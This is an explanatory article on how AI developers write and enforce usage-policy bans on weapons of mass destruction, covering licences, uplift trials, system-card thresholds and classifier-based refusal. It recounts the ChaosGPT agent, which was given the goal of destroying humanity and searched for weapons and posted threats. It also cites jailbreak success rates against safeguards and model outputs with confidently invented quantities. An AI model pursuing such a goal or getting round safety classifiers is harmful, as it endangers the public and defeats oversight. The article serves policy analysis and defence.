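# How AI developers ban catastrophic uses of their models, and how far the bans can be enforced

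## What an acceptable use policy is and which catastrophes it is meant to prevent

An acceptable use policy, or usage policy, is an AI developer's binding list of what users may not do with its models. Most entries concern everyday abuse, such as spam, fraud, harassment and fake reviews. A few concern weapons that can kill very large numbers of people and attacks on critical infrastructure. These are meant to prevent catastrophic misuse, which is the deliberate use of a model to cause mass death or comparable damage, up to human extinction.

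The models are mostly large language models, programs that are trained on vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. They are general tools, and much of what they can help with is dual use, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, a vaccine researcher and a person planning an epidemic need to understand many of the same things about viruses. A developer that blocked the whole subject would also block a good deal of medicine, so it has to forbid harmful purposes instead and find a way to enforce the ban.

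Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, gathered the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct prohibitions. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but weapons appeared in only seven. That number is low partly because Klyman counted only what a policy named outright, and a general ban on illegal activity would also cover most weapons work. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both named weapons at the time and have since rewritten their policies.

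### How the policy binds users

A published list of banned uses binds nobody until the developer makes it part of an agreement. How the developer does this depends on where the model runs.

A hosted model runs on the developer's own servers, and people reach it through an app or through an API, a channel by which other software sends requests and receives answers. When they sign up, they accept terms of service that incorporate the policy. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or use another company's product with Claude inside it. Marks & Clerk's *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the version that took effect on 12 November 2026, warns that a company running a customer chatbot on Claude may breach the policy because of what its customers type, and advises such companies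 to check that their own terms of use cover this.

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's servers. The developer can't close a user's account, so it puts the restrictions into the copyright licence that comes with the download. Meta did this with its Llama 2 model, and by Klyman's count more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence. In a shorter post under the same title, Klyman points out that nobody had yet tested the legality of enforcing one well-known family of such licences, and that few people are paid to enforce them. He adds that an unenforced rule can still dissuade people, because most users are not bad actors and will follow a clear policy. This is a fair point about spam or unlicensed medical advice, but a much weaker one about mass murder, because the people who would attempt it are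 the least likely to care about breaching a licence.

An acceptable use policy differs from two similar documents, the model card and the model behaviour policy. A model card is the information sheet that a developer publishes alongside a model, and it often lists uses the developer did not intend. Klyman notes that model cards are not enforceable contracts, so a user who ignores one has not broken an agreement. A model behaviour policy is a developer's set of rules for what the model itself does, and these only partly overlap with the rules for users. Many developers train their models to be polite, but a user who gets a rude poem out of one has not broken a contract. A user who tricks a model into helping with a weapon has violated the acceptable use policy, even though the model provided the help. When a safeguard blocks a harmless question about virology, the user has done nothing wrong.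 Under Anthropic's policy, running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

### From approval to monitoring

OpenAI used to require software developers to submit products built on its models for review and wait for approval before launching them, according to the changelog at the end of its *Usage policies* (2025). From 25 October 2022, developers still had to submit their products but could launch them without waiting for approval, as long as they complied with the policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT came out, OpenAI stopped requiring developers to register their products and said it would instead use "automated and manual methods to monitor for policy violations".

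The changelog gives no reason for the change, but the old system probably could not have worked for a product open to the general public. Prior approval was also limited because a reviewer saw the application but not the people who would later use it. It did, however, mean that someone at the company looked at a use before it began, which matters for irreversible harm because a later review may come too late. Developers have since brought back a form of prior approval for the riskiest fields through verified access programmes, which loosen safeguards for users after the developer has checked their identity and purpose. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program are examples.

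For everybody else, the ban now depends on a chain of measures, each of which adds something that the one before it lacks.

1. The written rule tells users what the developer forbids and gives the developer a contractual right to act.
2. Trained refusal makes the model itself decline prohibited requests, so that most of them fail without anyone at the company having to look.
3. A classifier, a separate model that scores inputs or outputs for prohibited content, can trigger a block or a review when the main model would have answered.
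4. Account monitoring picks up patterns that no single message reveals.
5. A sanction takes access away from the person who broke the rule; Anthropic's range runs from a warning through throttling to termination.
6. An outside check lets people who do not work for the developer find out whether the other five measures operate as the developer claims.

The main threat to refusals and classifiers is the jailbreak, an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A universal jailbreak works on most prohibited questions, so it is far more useful to someone working on a long project, who would otherwise have to get past the safeguards again at every step.

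Three easily confused measures describe how well a classifier or any other detector works. Recall is the share of real violations that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real violations. Suppose that a million messages include 100 real violations, and that a classifier flags 90 of those along with 1,000 harmless messages. Its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is only about 0.1%, but its precision is about 8%, so about eleven of every twelve messages it flags are harmless. Catastrophic misuse is very rare among the things people do with language models, so detectors for it tend to have low precision even when their false positive rate is low.

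Account monitoring lets a developer judge and sanction a user based on the pattern of activity across an account rather than a single message. This account-level enforcement requires records, but some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their inputs and outputs after processing. The developer therefore has much less activity to examine for those customers.

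### Which routes to mass death the bans cover

Anthropic's policy bans work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It separately bans disrupting critical infrastructure such as power grids, water treatment and emergency services. OpenAI's policy covers both CBRN and conventional weapons, and its general ban on destroying or breaching other people's systems covers attacks on infrastructure.

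These routes differ in how far the harm can spread and in the obstacles an attacker faces. A chemical weapon harms the people it reaches, so the toll grows roughly with the amount an attacker can make and deliver. A radiological device contaminates a particular place. An attack on a power grid or a water supply kills mostly indirectly, when hospitals, cooling and clean water fail, and the deaths slow once engineers restore service. Nuclear weapons could kill far more people, but they need fissile material, which is scarce, closely guarded and impossible to obtain from a chatbot's advice alone.

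Biological weapons dominate discussion of extinction by misuse for two reasons. A contagious pathogen copies itself, so an attacker only has to start one outbreak and the victims spread it from there. The obstacles also lie more in knowledge and laboratory skill than in getting hold of a guarded raw material, and a language model might supply the knowledge. These reasons establish that biology is the worst of the routes, but not that it could kill everyone. No pandemic on record has come near to killing all of humanity, and some people live in very isolated places. An extinction-level pathogen would presumably have to be worse than anything nature has produced.

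Developers' risk frameworks reflect that difference by treating known and novel weapons separately. Anthropic used two thresholds in the system card (a long report on a model's tests and risks) it published for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and deploy known types of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. CB-2 covers novel weapons with potential consequences "far beyond those of past catastrophes such as COVID-19".

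Catastrophic harm and existential harm differ, although the same word is often used for both. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, sets a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; committing a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. On its face, the second item does not cover a person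 who uses a model to attack a power grid and supervises it throughout, although the usage policies forbid this.

Anthropic uses both meanings of "catastrophic". According to a footnote in the April card, its voluntary safety framework reserves the word for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, while its framework for regulatory compliance starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Readers need to know which definition applies to interpret a finding that "catastrophic risk is low". The usage policies don't distinguish between these levels of harm, so the same clause covers a poisoning that kills sixty people and an engineered plague.

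### Whether models help

A ban on using models for weapons matters only if models are of some use for weapons. The relevant measure is uplift, which is how much using the model increases a person's ability to cause harm, compared with other available means. For example, a model that repeats the contents of a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook.

The best public test so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI tools and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The participants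 worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its known genetic sequence, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers assessed the results without knowing which group had produced them.

The main outcome was completion of three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus that laboratories use routinely. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759).

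The trial produced only nine successes in all, too few to give much evidence either way on whether the models helped. The result is compatible with an AI-group success rate anywhere from about a quarter of the internet group's to more than two and a half times it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of roughly 19% and 40%, but the work proved far harder. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The more detailed results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, most clearly in cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of conventional significance), and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. An analysis that pooled all the tasks, which the team devised after seeing the results, put the effect at about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74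 to 2.62.

Some details help explain why the effect was small. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense if the hard parts are things people need to see done. The models often produced wrong genetic sequences, which novices would have had trouble noticing. Heavy users of the models did no better in cell culture than light users.

The trial also made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. But it made other things harder than they might be for a real attacker, because the participants were novices at using AI as well as at biology, could work on the problem only during sessions, and used models from the middle of 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. No comparable laboratory trial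 with 2026 models has appeared.

For newer models, the evidence comes mainly from the developers. In the April card, Anthropic treated Mythos Preview as a CB-1 model but judged it short of CB-2, and conceded that it is hard to be confident whether any model passes the CB-1 threshold. When biology PhDs used the model to construct catastrophic scenarios on paper, none produced a plan without critical shortcomings. Experts working with it consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic measured this uplift against the tools available in 2023, before models were very capable, which will tend to give a larger estimate than Hong and colleagues' comparison with the internet of 2025.

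Two months later the tone had changed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, again placed it at CB-1 and below CB-2, but called the second judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Without its safeguards, the company wrote, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors. Three exercises stand behind this:

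- Ten PhD chemists worked separately on a novel-agent scenario, seven with the model and three with only the internet. Uplift for those with the model clustered at "moderate", and Anthropic reports a significant advantage over the internet group. Three people make a very small control group.
- Expert red-teamers (specialists who probe a model for dangerous abilities) described it as a multiplier of the speed and breadth of expert research. They also found arithmetic errors, over-optimistic plans and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones.
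- Six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary crop disease. Three were specialists in plant disease and three were not. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, and graders estimated that the teams' plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

The last result worried Anthropic most, because it suggests that the model cancelled out the advantage of rare expertise. But it comes from six teams working on a defensive problem, and nobody carried out their plans. Hong and colleagues' trial shows how much can go wrong between a good plan and a working experiment, though their participants were novices, and a trained biologist with the same plan would get further.

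Anthropic had also changed the threshold. In April it admitted that, on a very literal reading, its wording for CB-2 already covered Mythos Preview and many other models, and said it would probably revise the wording. By June CB-2 required that a model functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of novel weapons. The new wording may well describe the danger better. But Anthropic sells the model, writes the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it, so its judgement that a model is "below CB-2" is best read as the considered opinion of an interested party.

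Later models have been steadily more capable, but Anthropic's verdict has not changed. In September it again put Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 and short of CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. According to its system card, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that the work participants produced with it in one planning exercise would otherwise have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, though no report so far had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The public version, Fable 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, as Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports. Companies don't readily turn away that much business, so the block is some evidence that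 Anthropic believes its own assessment.

Little is publicly known about whether anyone is trying to use AI models to cause such catastrophes. In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported the company's statement that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That description leaves the scientists' intentions unclear, because it would also fit much legitimate work on dangerous pathogens.

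## Writing the prohibition

The scientists whom Anthropic blocked in September 2026 show why a ban is hard to write. The same experiment on a dangerous pathogen can be part of a weapons programme or the search for a treatment, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether a violation depends on what the user does, what the model writes, what the user intends, or what happens as a result. Most policies combine these tests, sometimes within one sentence, and the combination matters a good deal when a case is unclear.

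### Acts, content, intentions and consequences

The current policies of OpenAI and Anthropic mainly ban acts. OpenAI's policy, in the version effective from 20 November 2026, covers weapons in a single line, which bans "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" (the E stands for explosives). Anthropic's policy has a section headed "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", with six entries. A ban on acts tells users fairly clearly what to avoid, and the developer doesn't have to prove a motive. It also allows harmless work, whoever does it. Anthropic states that its prohibitions don't exclude any industry as such, so an arms manufacturer could presumably use Claude for payroll but not to design missiles. The drawback is that most of the act takes place outside the conversation, so the developer has to guess what the user is doing in a laboratory.

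A ban on content avoids that guesswork, because all the evidence is in the conversation. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) took this approach, at least in its layout. Each of its seven main headings named a type of content, such as "Violent, hateful, or threatening content", and the banned material listed under them included instructions for committing crimes. Classifiers can also score content. But the same paragraph on how epidemics spread may appear in a public health manual and in an attacker's notes. Developers also need to let people show dangerous text to a model, for instance to have it sorted or flagged. Klyman notes that content restrictions generally apply to requests to generate such material, and that models will classify it when asked. Content bans fit even less well now that models work as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only writing replies.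 An agent that places an order or runs equipment may produce very little text worth banning.

Intention separates the vaccine researcher from the poisoner, and some of Anthropic's rules depend on it. Its current policy, for example, forbids compiling dossiers on people "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The weapons section has no equivalent test. That omission is probably justified, because a developer can't observe intention and an attacker can easily lie about it. If the ban depended on purpose alone, a patient liar would fare better than an honest student who phrased a question badly.

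A developer can also define a ban by the consequences it is meant to prevent. xAI, the company behind the Grok models, bans "critically harming" human life, a phrase that covers any method, including those nobody has thought of yet. *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (Biddle, 2024) reports that OpenAI's policy until 10 January 2024 similarly prohibited activity with a high risk of physical harm, and gave weapons development and military use as examples. A rule against causing mass death is no use if it applies only after the deaths have happened, so the drafter has to extend it to risks or attempts. Somebody must then estimate how likely the harm is, which neither the user nor the company can always do in advance.

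OpenAI abandoned that formula on 10 January 2024, when it removed the ban on military use but kept the ban on weapons development. Its changelog describes the revision as making the policies clearer and giving more service-specific guidance. It doesn't mention the removal, so anyone who relied on it would have missed the most consequential edit. Klyman cites reports that OpenAI made the change to ease partnerships with militaries.

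For weapons of mass destruction, acts seem the best of the four bases for a ban. The harm is irreversible, so the rule has to apply during preparation, when there are no consequences yet and the intention is still hidden. Both companies reinforce this rule with a ban that doesn't depend on the user's ultimate purpose. Anthropic forbids users to bypass its safeguards without authorisation, and names jailbreaking as an example, while OpenAI forbids "circumventing our safeguards". A developer that catches someone doing this can act without working out what the person wanted the answers for. These bans also restrict outsiders who test safeguards in good faith, and OpenAI's policy prohibits "unsolicited safety testing" by name.

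### Lists and catch-alls

A drafter also has to choose how much to spell out. Developers differed on this in April 2024, when only seven of the 30 policies in Klyman's survey named weapons. The seven belonged to AI2 (a non-profit research institute), Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Stability AI. The policies of Google and the three Chinese developers in the sample, Baidu, DeepSeek and 01.ai, did not name weapons.

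A policy could ban many uses without banning weapons. Cohere, a Canadian developer, listed 46 prohibited uses, as many as OpenAI, but weapons were not among them. Anthropic had the longest list, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates the shortest, with six. Klyman suspects that political and reputational pressure shaped some of these lists more than any assessment of harm, since more policies banned disinformation (26) than child sexual abuse material (21). He also found that developers who release their models' weights banned slightly more uses on average than those who keep them private (24.5 against 20). One explanation he offers is that a developer who can't enforce bans against individual users loses little by adding another.

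The policies that left weapons out still had a general ban on illegal content, which Klyman found in all 30 policies. More than 40 of the 127 categories concerned potentially illegal material. He points out that a catch-all ban makes a policy more adaptable, because its scope changes with the law.

A catch-all ban on illegal use is weakest in some of the cases that matter most here. Anthropic's version forbids users to violate applicable laws "in your jurisdiction", but a government's weapons programme may be lawful in its own jurisdiction, and research that could lead to a new kind of weapon may be legal because no legislature has considered it. A ban that names weapons applies in both cases.

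According to Klyman, the Chinese companies Baidu and DeepSeek banned content that endangered national security, subverted state power or undermined national unity, in language drawn from the Chinese government's safety requirements for generative AI. That language would certainly cover help with a biological attack on China. It would less clearly cover help with an attack on another country, which would have to fall under the general ban on illegal activity.

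Some models came with no list of banned uses. In the same survey, Mistral's policy applied to its hosted service, while people who downloaded its Mixtral-8x7B model received it under a standard open-source licence without use restrictions. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 in the same way. The findings date from 2024, and developers have since rewritten several of the policies. The findings still show that even a well-drafted ban on a company's website may not apply to downloaded copies of its model.

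The policies also differed widely, so a customer who switched from one developer's model to another's could come under different rules without noticing. For each pair of developers, Klyman measured how many of the 127 categories both named or both left out. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers in his sample, including Anthropic, whose policy matched each of the other six on fewer than 60% of the categories.

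A specific list has other advantages over a general phrase. Honest users can see what is banned, the people who build classifiers have a definition to work from, and violators find it harder to plead misunderstanding. The usual objection is that readers will think anything left off the list is permitted. Anthropic reduces that risk by opening each list with "This includes", which makes the entries examples under a broader heading. OpenAI's single line uses "including" in a similar way.

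OpenAI's ban lasts because it is short. The October 2025 version has the same wording, although models changed greatly over the following year. A general ban on developing weapons doesn't need amending every time somebody finds a new way to do it. But it gives a virologist very little help in deciding whether an experiment is banned, and in practice the detail ends up in internal guidance that users can't read. Anthropic's longer section makes more of that detail public, so people can also see its mistakes.

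### Exceptions for dual-use work

Anthropic's policy treats computer security and biology differently. Its section on computer systems forbids finding or exploiting vulnerabilities without the owner's authorisation, but explicitly allows security research on systems that users own or have permission to test. The surveillance section has an explicit exception for journalism and content moderation, and a ban on impersonation exempts clearly disclosed parody and fiction. The weapons section, which covers biology, has no exception for defensive research, medicine or fiction.

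There is a reasonable case for the difference. A computer system has an owner who can authorize a break-in in writing, but nobody can consent to a dangerous pathogen on behalf of everyone it might infect. With a written exception for biodefence, attackers would also know exactly which purpose to claim. But researchers who find no mention of their field can't tell whether the developer permits their work. Some will avoid useful work, and others will carry on and hope that nobody objects.

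OpenAI may, at its discretion, grant exceptions to specific partners case by case, after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Each exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This lets the company consider facts that no general clause could anticipate, but the public can't learn from the policy what OpenAI has allowed, or compare how it treated similar applicants.

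Anthropic's policy describes its verified access programmes as access "with adjusted safeguards" but doesn't say that approval suspends the prohibitions. On a literal reading, an approved biologist could get an answer that the ordinary service would have withheld and still breach the weapons section by using it. Anthropic surely doesn't intend to punish people for work it approved, but under this wording they have to trust that it won't.

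Both policies also allow some activities only under certain conditions. Anthropic's current policy lets users connect its models to equipment that releases, mixes or dispenses hazardous biological or chemical materials, provided that a qualified person can watch the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also enforce its own safe limits, whatever the model tells it to do. Laboratory automation that handles only non-hazardous materials inside enclosed instruments is exempt. OpenAI similarly forbids automating high-stakes actions in critical infrastructure without human review. Such conditions help most against accidents, because the qualified person could be the one who intends harm.

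### How Anthropic's weapons clause changed

Anthropic has rewritten its weapons clause three times since 2023, and the changes show what the earlier wordings missed. The policy that took effect on 15 September 2023 listed weapons among illegal or highly regulated goods, alongside drugs and sports betting. It barred users from designing, marketing, using or helping to distribute weapons, explosives, hazardous materials or anything else "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life".

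The version of 6 June 2024 kept that last phrase but changed the verbs. It added "produce" and "modify", so that the ban also covered making a weapon from an existing design. It dropped the ban on using weapons, but this probably changed little in practice, because someone who wanted help using a weapon they already had would still have breached the section on violence. It also added a separate section on critical infrastructure. Neither this version nor the 2023 policy mentioned biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

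Two archived copies of the 2024 policy carry the same effective date, but only one has a paragraph that allows Anthropic to tailor its restrictions in contracts with certain government customers. That paragraph, which is still in the current policy, allowed Anthropic to relax the clause for those customers without changing the clause's wording.

The revision that took effect on 15 September 2025 was the first to name the weapons that could kill on the largest scale. *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns*, a news article on the change, lists high-yield explosives and biological, nuclear, chemical and radiological weapons as the additions. In the copy kept by the tracking site ConductAtlas, *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), the ban also covers precursors and changes that help a weapon evade detection or medical countermeasures. If that copy is accurate, adding precursors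 was more useful than naming the weapons. The general wording of 2024 already covered a finished chemical weapon, but someone buying an ingredient with ordinary industrial uses could have argued that it wasn't "designed" to hurt anyone.

Anthropic drew little attention to any of this. Its *Usage policy update* (2025), the post announcing the revision, explained new rules on cyberattacks, political content, law enforcement and consumer-facing products. Anthropic presented the post as a summary of only some of the changes, and it did not cover the weapons clause.

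The current version is much longer, and its main target seems to be conventional weapons. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the revisions as clarifications of existing rules, informed by misuse the company had seen over the past year, including in weapons development. La Opinión's *Anthropic actualiza las reglas de Claude y prohíbe el maltrato extremo* (2026) reports that Anthropic added the detail in response to attempts to use its models to write guidance and control software for weapons. The section now covers software and components for targeting and fire control, and the arming of drones and other vehicles, additions that Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* also highlights. Under the older wording, a programmer could have claimed that code was not itself a weapon.

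For mass-casualty weapons, the 2026 text makes three changes that matter:

- It covers the whole path from design to use. The verbs now include acquiring, testing, deploying and planning the deployment, which restores the ban on use that the 2024 version had dropped and extends it to preparation.
- It names "weapons-critical technology", with the production of fissile material and enrichment as examples. Enrichment also supplies fuel for power stations, so a good deal depends on the words "weapons-critical".
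- It forbids modifying, designing or testing biological or chemical agents to adjust their "lethality, transmissibility, virulence, environmental persistence, or resistance to detection or medical countermeasures".

The last of these is the most important for catastrophic misuse, because it applies before a weapon exists. ConductAtlas's copy of the 2025 version lists modifications that defeat medical countermeasures as part of developing a weapon. The 2026 text prohibits modifying an agent in this way whether or not the user is developing a weapon, so a user can no longer defend the work as curiosity or say that nobody had decided what to do with the result.

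The entry is also drafted too broadly, because "adjust" covers decreases as well as increases. A scientist who weakens a virus to make a vaccine adjusts its virulence, and a chemist who reformulates a pesticide to break down faster adjusts its environmental persistence. Every entry falls under the heading "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", so the sensible reading excludes work unrelated to weapons. But that reading brings back the question of purpose, which the entry had seemed to remove. Replacing "adjust or optimize" with "increase" would allow the vaccine work and barely weaken the ban.

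The revisions also lifted the ban on marketing weapons. Under the 2023 and 2024 versions, a licensed gun shop that wrote its advertisements with Claude broke the rules. The current section forbids sales and transfers only when they are illegal. This change is unrelated to mass death, but it fits the general shift from a rule about regulated goods to one about building and using weapons.

### Extinction and the ChaosGPT case

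Neither Anthropic's current usage policy nor OpenAI's mentions human extinction. xAI's ban on critically harming human life comes closer because it names an outcome, but it would also cover a single death. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out how the model itself should behave, includes an absolute ban on helping anyone kill or disempower a large part of humanity.

So the company has written the rule for its model in terms of an outcome and the rule for its users in terms of weapons. This makes some sense, because a model has to decide on the spot about requests that nobody foresaw, and a list of known weapons won't help it with an unknown one. A contract has to let the company justify closing an account, and it is easier to show that someone worked on a nerve agent than that someone was trying to end the human race. Klyman describes a model behaviour policy as one way of embedding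 the usage policy in the model, but on this point the model's rule is broader than the usage policy.

A ban that lists weapons can miss other catastrophic uses. In April 2023, for example, an anonymous user set up an agent called ChaosGPT and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It was built on Auto-GPT, an open-source program that used OpenAI's models to break a goal into steps and carry them out. ChaosGPT got no further than searching the web for powerful weapons, posting threats on Twitter and trying to recruit another AI agent, which declined.

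ChaosGPT did not develop, procure or use a weapon, so OpenAI's current weapons rule would not obviously have applied to it. The consequence-based rule that OpenAI had at the time would also have been an awkward fit. It covered activity with a high risk of physical harm, and a program that looked up bombs and wrote tweets posed almost no such risk. The case was alarming because of the program's goal, which only a rule about intentions would have addressed directly.

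Today, other clauses in both policies would prohibit an attempt to kill everyone. OpenAI forbids using its services for "terrorism or violence", and Anthropic forbids facilitating any act of violence against individuals or groups. Anthropic's policy also makes users responsible for what their agents do through tools, browsers and connected systems, even when the agent chose the steps itself. But the same clauses cover helping to plan a bar fight, and they don't distinguish an attempt to kill everyone as a more serious violation.

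The lack of a distinction matters mainly inside the company, where staff turn the policy into classifiers and instructions for reviewers. A team that works from a list of weapons will look for pathogens, toxic chemicals and fissile material, but it may have no way to detect an openly stated plan to kill everybody by a method not yet chosen.

One objection to an extinction clause is that it would catch mostly jokes, philosophy seminars and science fiction. People type that they want to destroy the world for many reasons, and ChaosGPT itself may have been a stunt. A workable clause would have to require a real step towards the goal, such as giving it to an agent that can act. Such a clause would be narrow, have little downside and name the worst case in the contract. The constitution's reference to disempowerment would be harder to copy into a usage policy. A policy can ban election fraud and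 unlawful surveillance, as Anthropic's does, but a gradual and mostly legal concentration of power involves no single act that a clause could describe.

### Four requests under three clauses

To show how the approaches differ, the table applies Anthropic's weapons section, OpenAI's weapons line and xAI's ban on critically harming human life to the same four requests, with each clause read without the rest of its policy. The requests come from a student who asks why people can catch some infections twice, a biodefence laboratory that wants to alter a pathogen to learn whether existing treatments would still work, a novelist who wants a plot about a released plague, and a user who tells an agent to wipe out humanity.

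| Request | Anthropic's weapons section | OpenAI's weapons line | xAI's harm clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's question on immunity | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Biodefence study | Banned on a literal reading | Allowed, unless it counts as weapons development | Depends on what happens later |
| Novel's plot | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Agent told to wipe out humanity | No breach until it starts work on a weapon | No breach until it starts work on a weapon | Banned at once, if attempts count |

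All three allow the student's question because none of them bans a subject. The answer might mention how infections escape immunity, which is close to the resistance to medical countermeasures in Anthropic's section, but the student isn't modifying, designing or testing anything. A clause banning content about evading immunity would have prohibited the question and much of any immunology course.

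The novelist's ordinary requests are allowed for a similar reason. A plot needs a villain, a release and a city in panic, and none of that is weapons design. Anthropic's section has no exception for fiction, so it would still prohibit a request for a method that would work. OpenAI's line would probably prohibit it too, though one could argue that someone who only writes about a weapon isn't developing one. xAI's clause is the weakest here, because a working method that exists only on the page hasn't harmed anyone yet.

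The clauses differ most on the biodefence study. Anthropic's text prohibits altering an agent to adjust its resistance to medical countermeasures, which is exactly what the laboratory proposes to do. The laboratory's only defence is to point to the section heading and argue that research into treatments is not weapons development. Under OpenAI's line, this argument comes first, and the laboratory has a good chance of winning it. It may still need permission, because biodefence is often a national security purpose, for which a separate entry requires OpenAI's review and approval. Under xAI's clause, the laboratory can't know at the time of the request whether the study is allowed, because that depends on the outcome. The study could lead to a better drug and harm nobody, or the altered pathogen could escape and cause enormous harm.

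The clause that was least useful for the laboratory is the most useful for the genocidal agent, because it is the only one of the three that covers the user's goal. The two weapons clauses don't apply until the agent chooses a weapon. If it attacked water supplies instead, neither would apply, and the developer would have to use its rules on infrastructure or on other people's systems. Anthropic and OpenAI can both still act at the outset under their bans on violence. But a reviewer who checked only the weapons rules would find a possible violation by the laboratory and none yet by the user who asked the agent to kill everyone.

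## Blocking prohibited requests as they are made

A developer has to decide whether to block each message while the user waits, and it receives far too many for people to read, so it enforces its policy with software. A phrase like "weapons development" is too vague for software to apply, because it doesn't settle which chemistry questions a model should answer or whether a biodefence laboratory's request counts. The developer first has to write out in much more detail what it allows and forbids, then generate examples of each and train models on them.

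### From a written rule to a trained refusal

Before it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run code, OpenAI worked with biosecurity experts on a detailed classification of biological content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) sets out the three most important categories:

- Biological weaponization is help that OpenAI considers unlikely to have any legitimate use.
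- High-risk dual use is any help that would meaningfully advance the design, modification, growth or deployment of a self-replicating agent, even if the purpose is a vaccine.
- Low-risk dual use is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse every request for weaponization help and to give only general answers on dual-use topics. These limits go well beyond the usage policy. The model withholds a detailed protocol even from a vaccine researcher who isn't developing a weapon, because the request falls into the high-risk category.

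*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic turns such a list into a working safeguard. The paper calls the list a constitution, though it is separate from the constitution that governs Claude's behaviour. The list covers both harmful and harmless requests. For chemical weapons, the harmful requests include purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless ones include explaining high-school chemistry. Without the harmless examples, the safeguard would refuse far too much ordinary chemistry.

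A language model without refusal training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. Software translates and rephrases them so that the safeguard also recognises the content in other languages and wordings. Another model generates new attacks based on known ones. Anthropic adds a pool of harmless material from contractors. When a new threat appears, staff can edit the list and generate new examples without waiting for real ones.

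Developers use similar material to train the main model to refuse. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI used both synthetic examples and real conversations, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

Refusal training alone used to be a weak defence against people trying to get round it. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of prompts from one of their test programmes against several versions of the same model. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training lowered that only to about 14%. Adding a classifier on the inputs cut the rate to 2%, and adding a second on the outputs cut it to 0.5%. With its training alone, ChatGPT agent did better, replying safely to 87.9% of a set of difficult prompts from testers with relevant PhDs, which still left about one in eight for the other safeguards to catch.

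OpenAI reports that Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of adversarial prompts about severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison exaggerates the progress, because OpenAI produced the prompts by having other models attack its earlier models, which were bound to do badly. But half the prompts came from an attacking model that played no part in Astra's training, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the high score. The cheaper models in the same family scored lower, at 81.3% for GPT-6 Sol and 73.0% for GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI treats both as highly capable in biology, so an attacker could use one of them instead of Astra. These figures are for the models without the classifiers that surround them in normal use.

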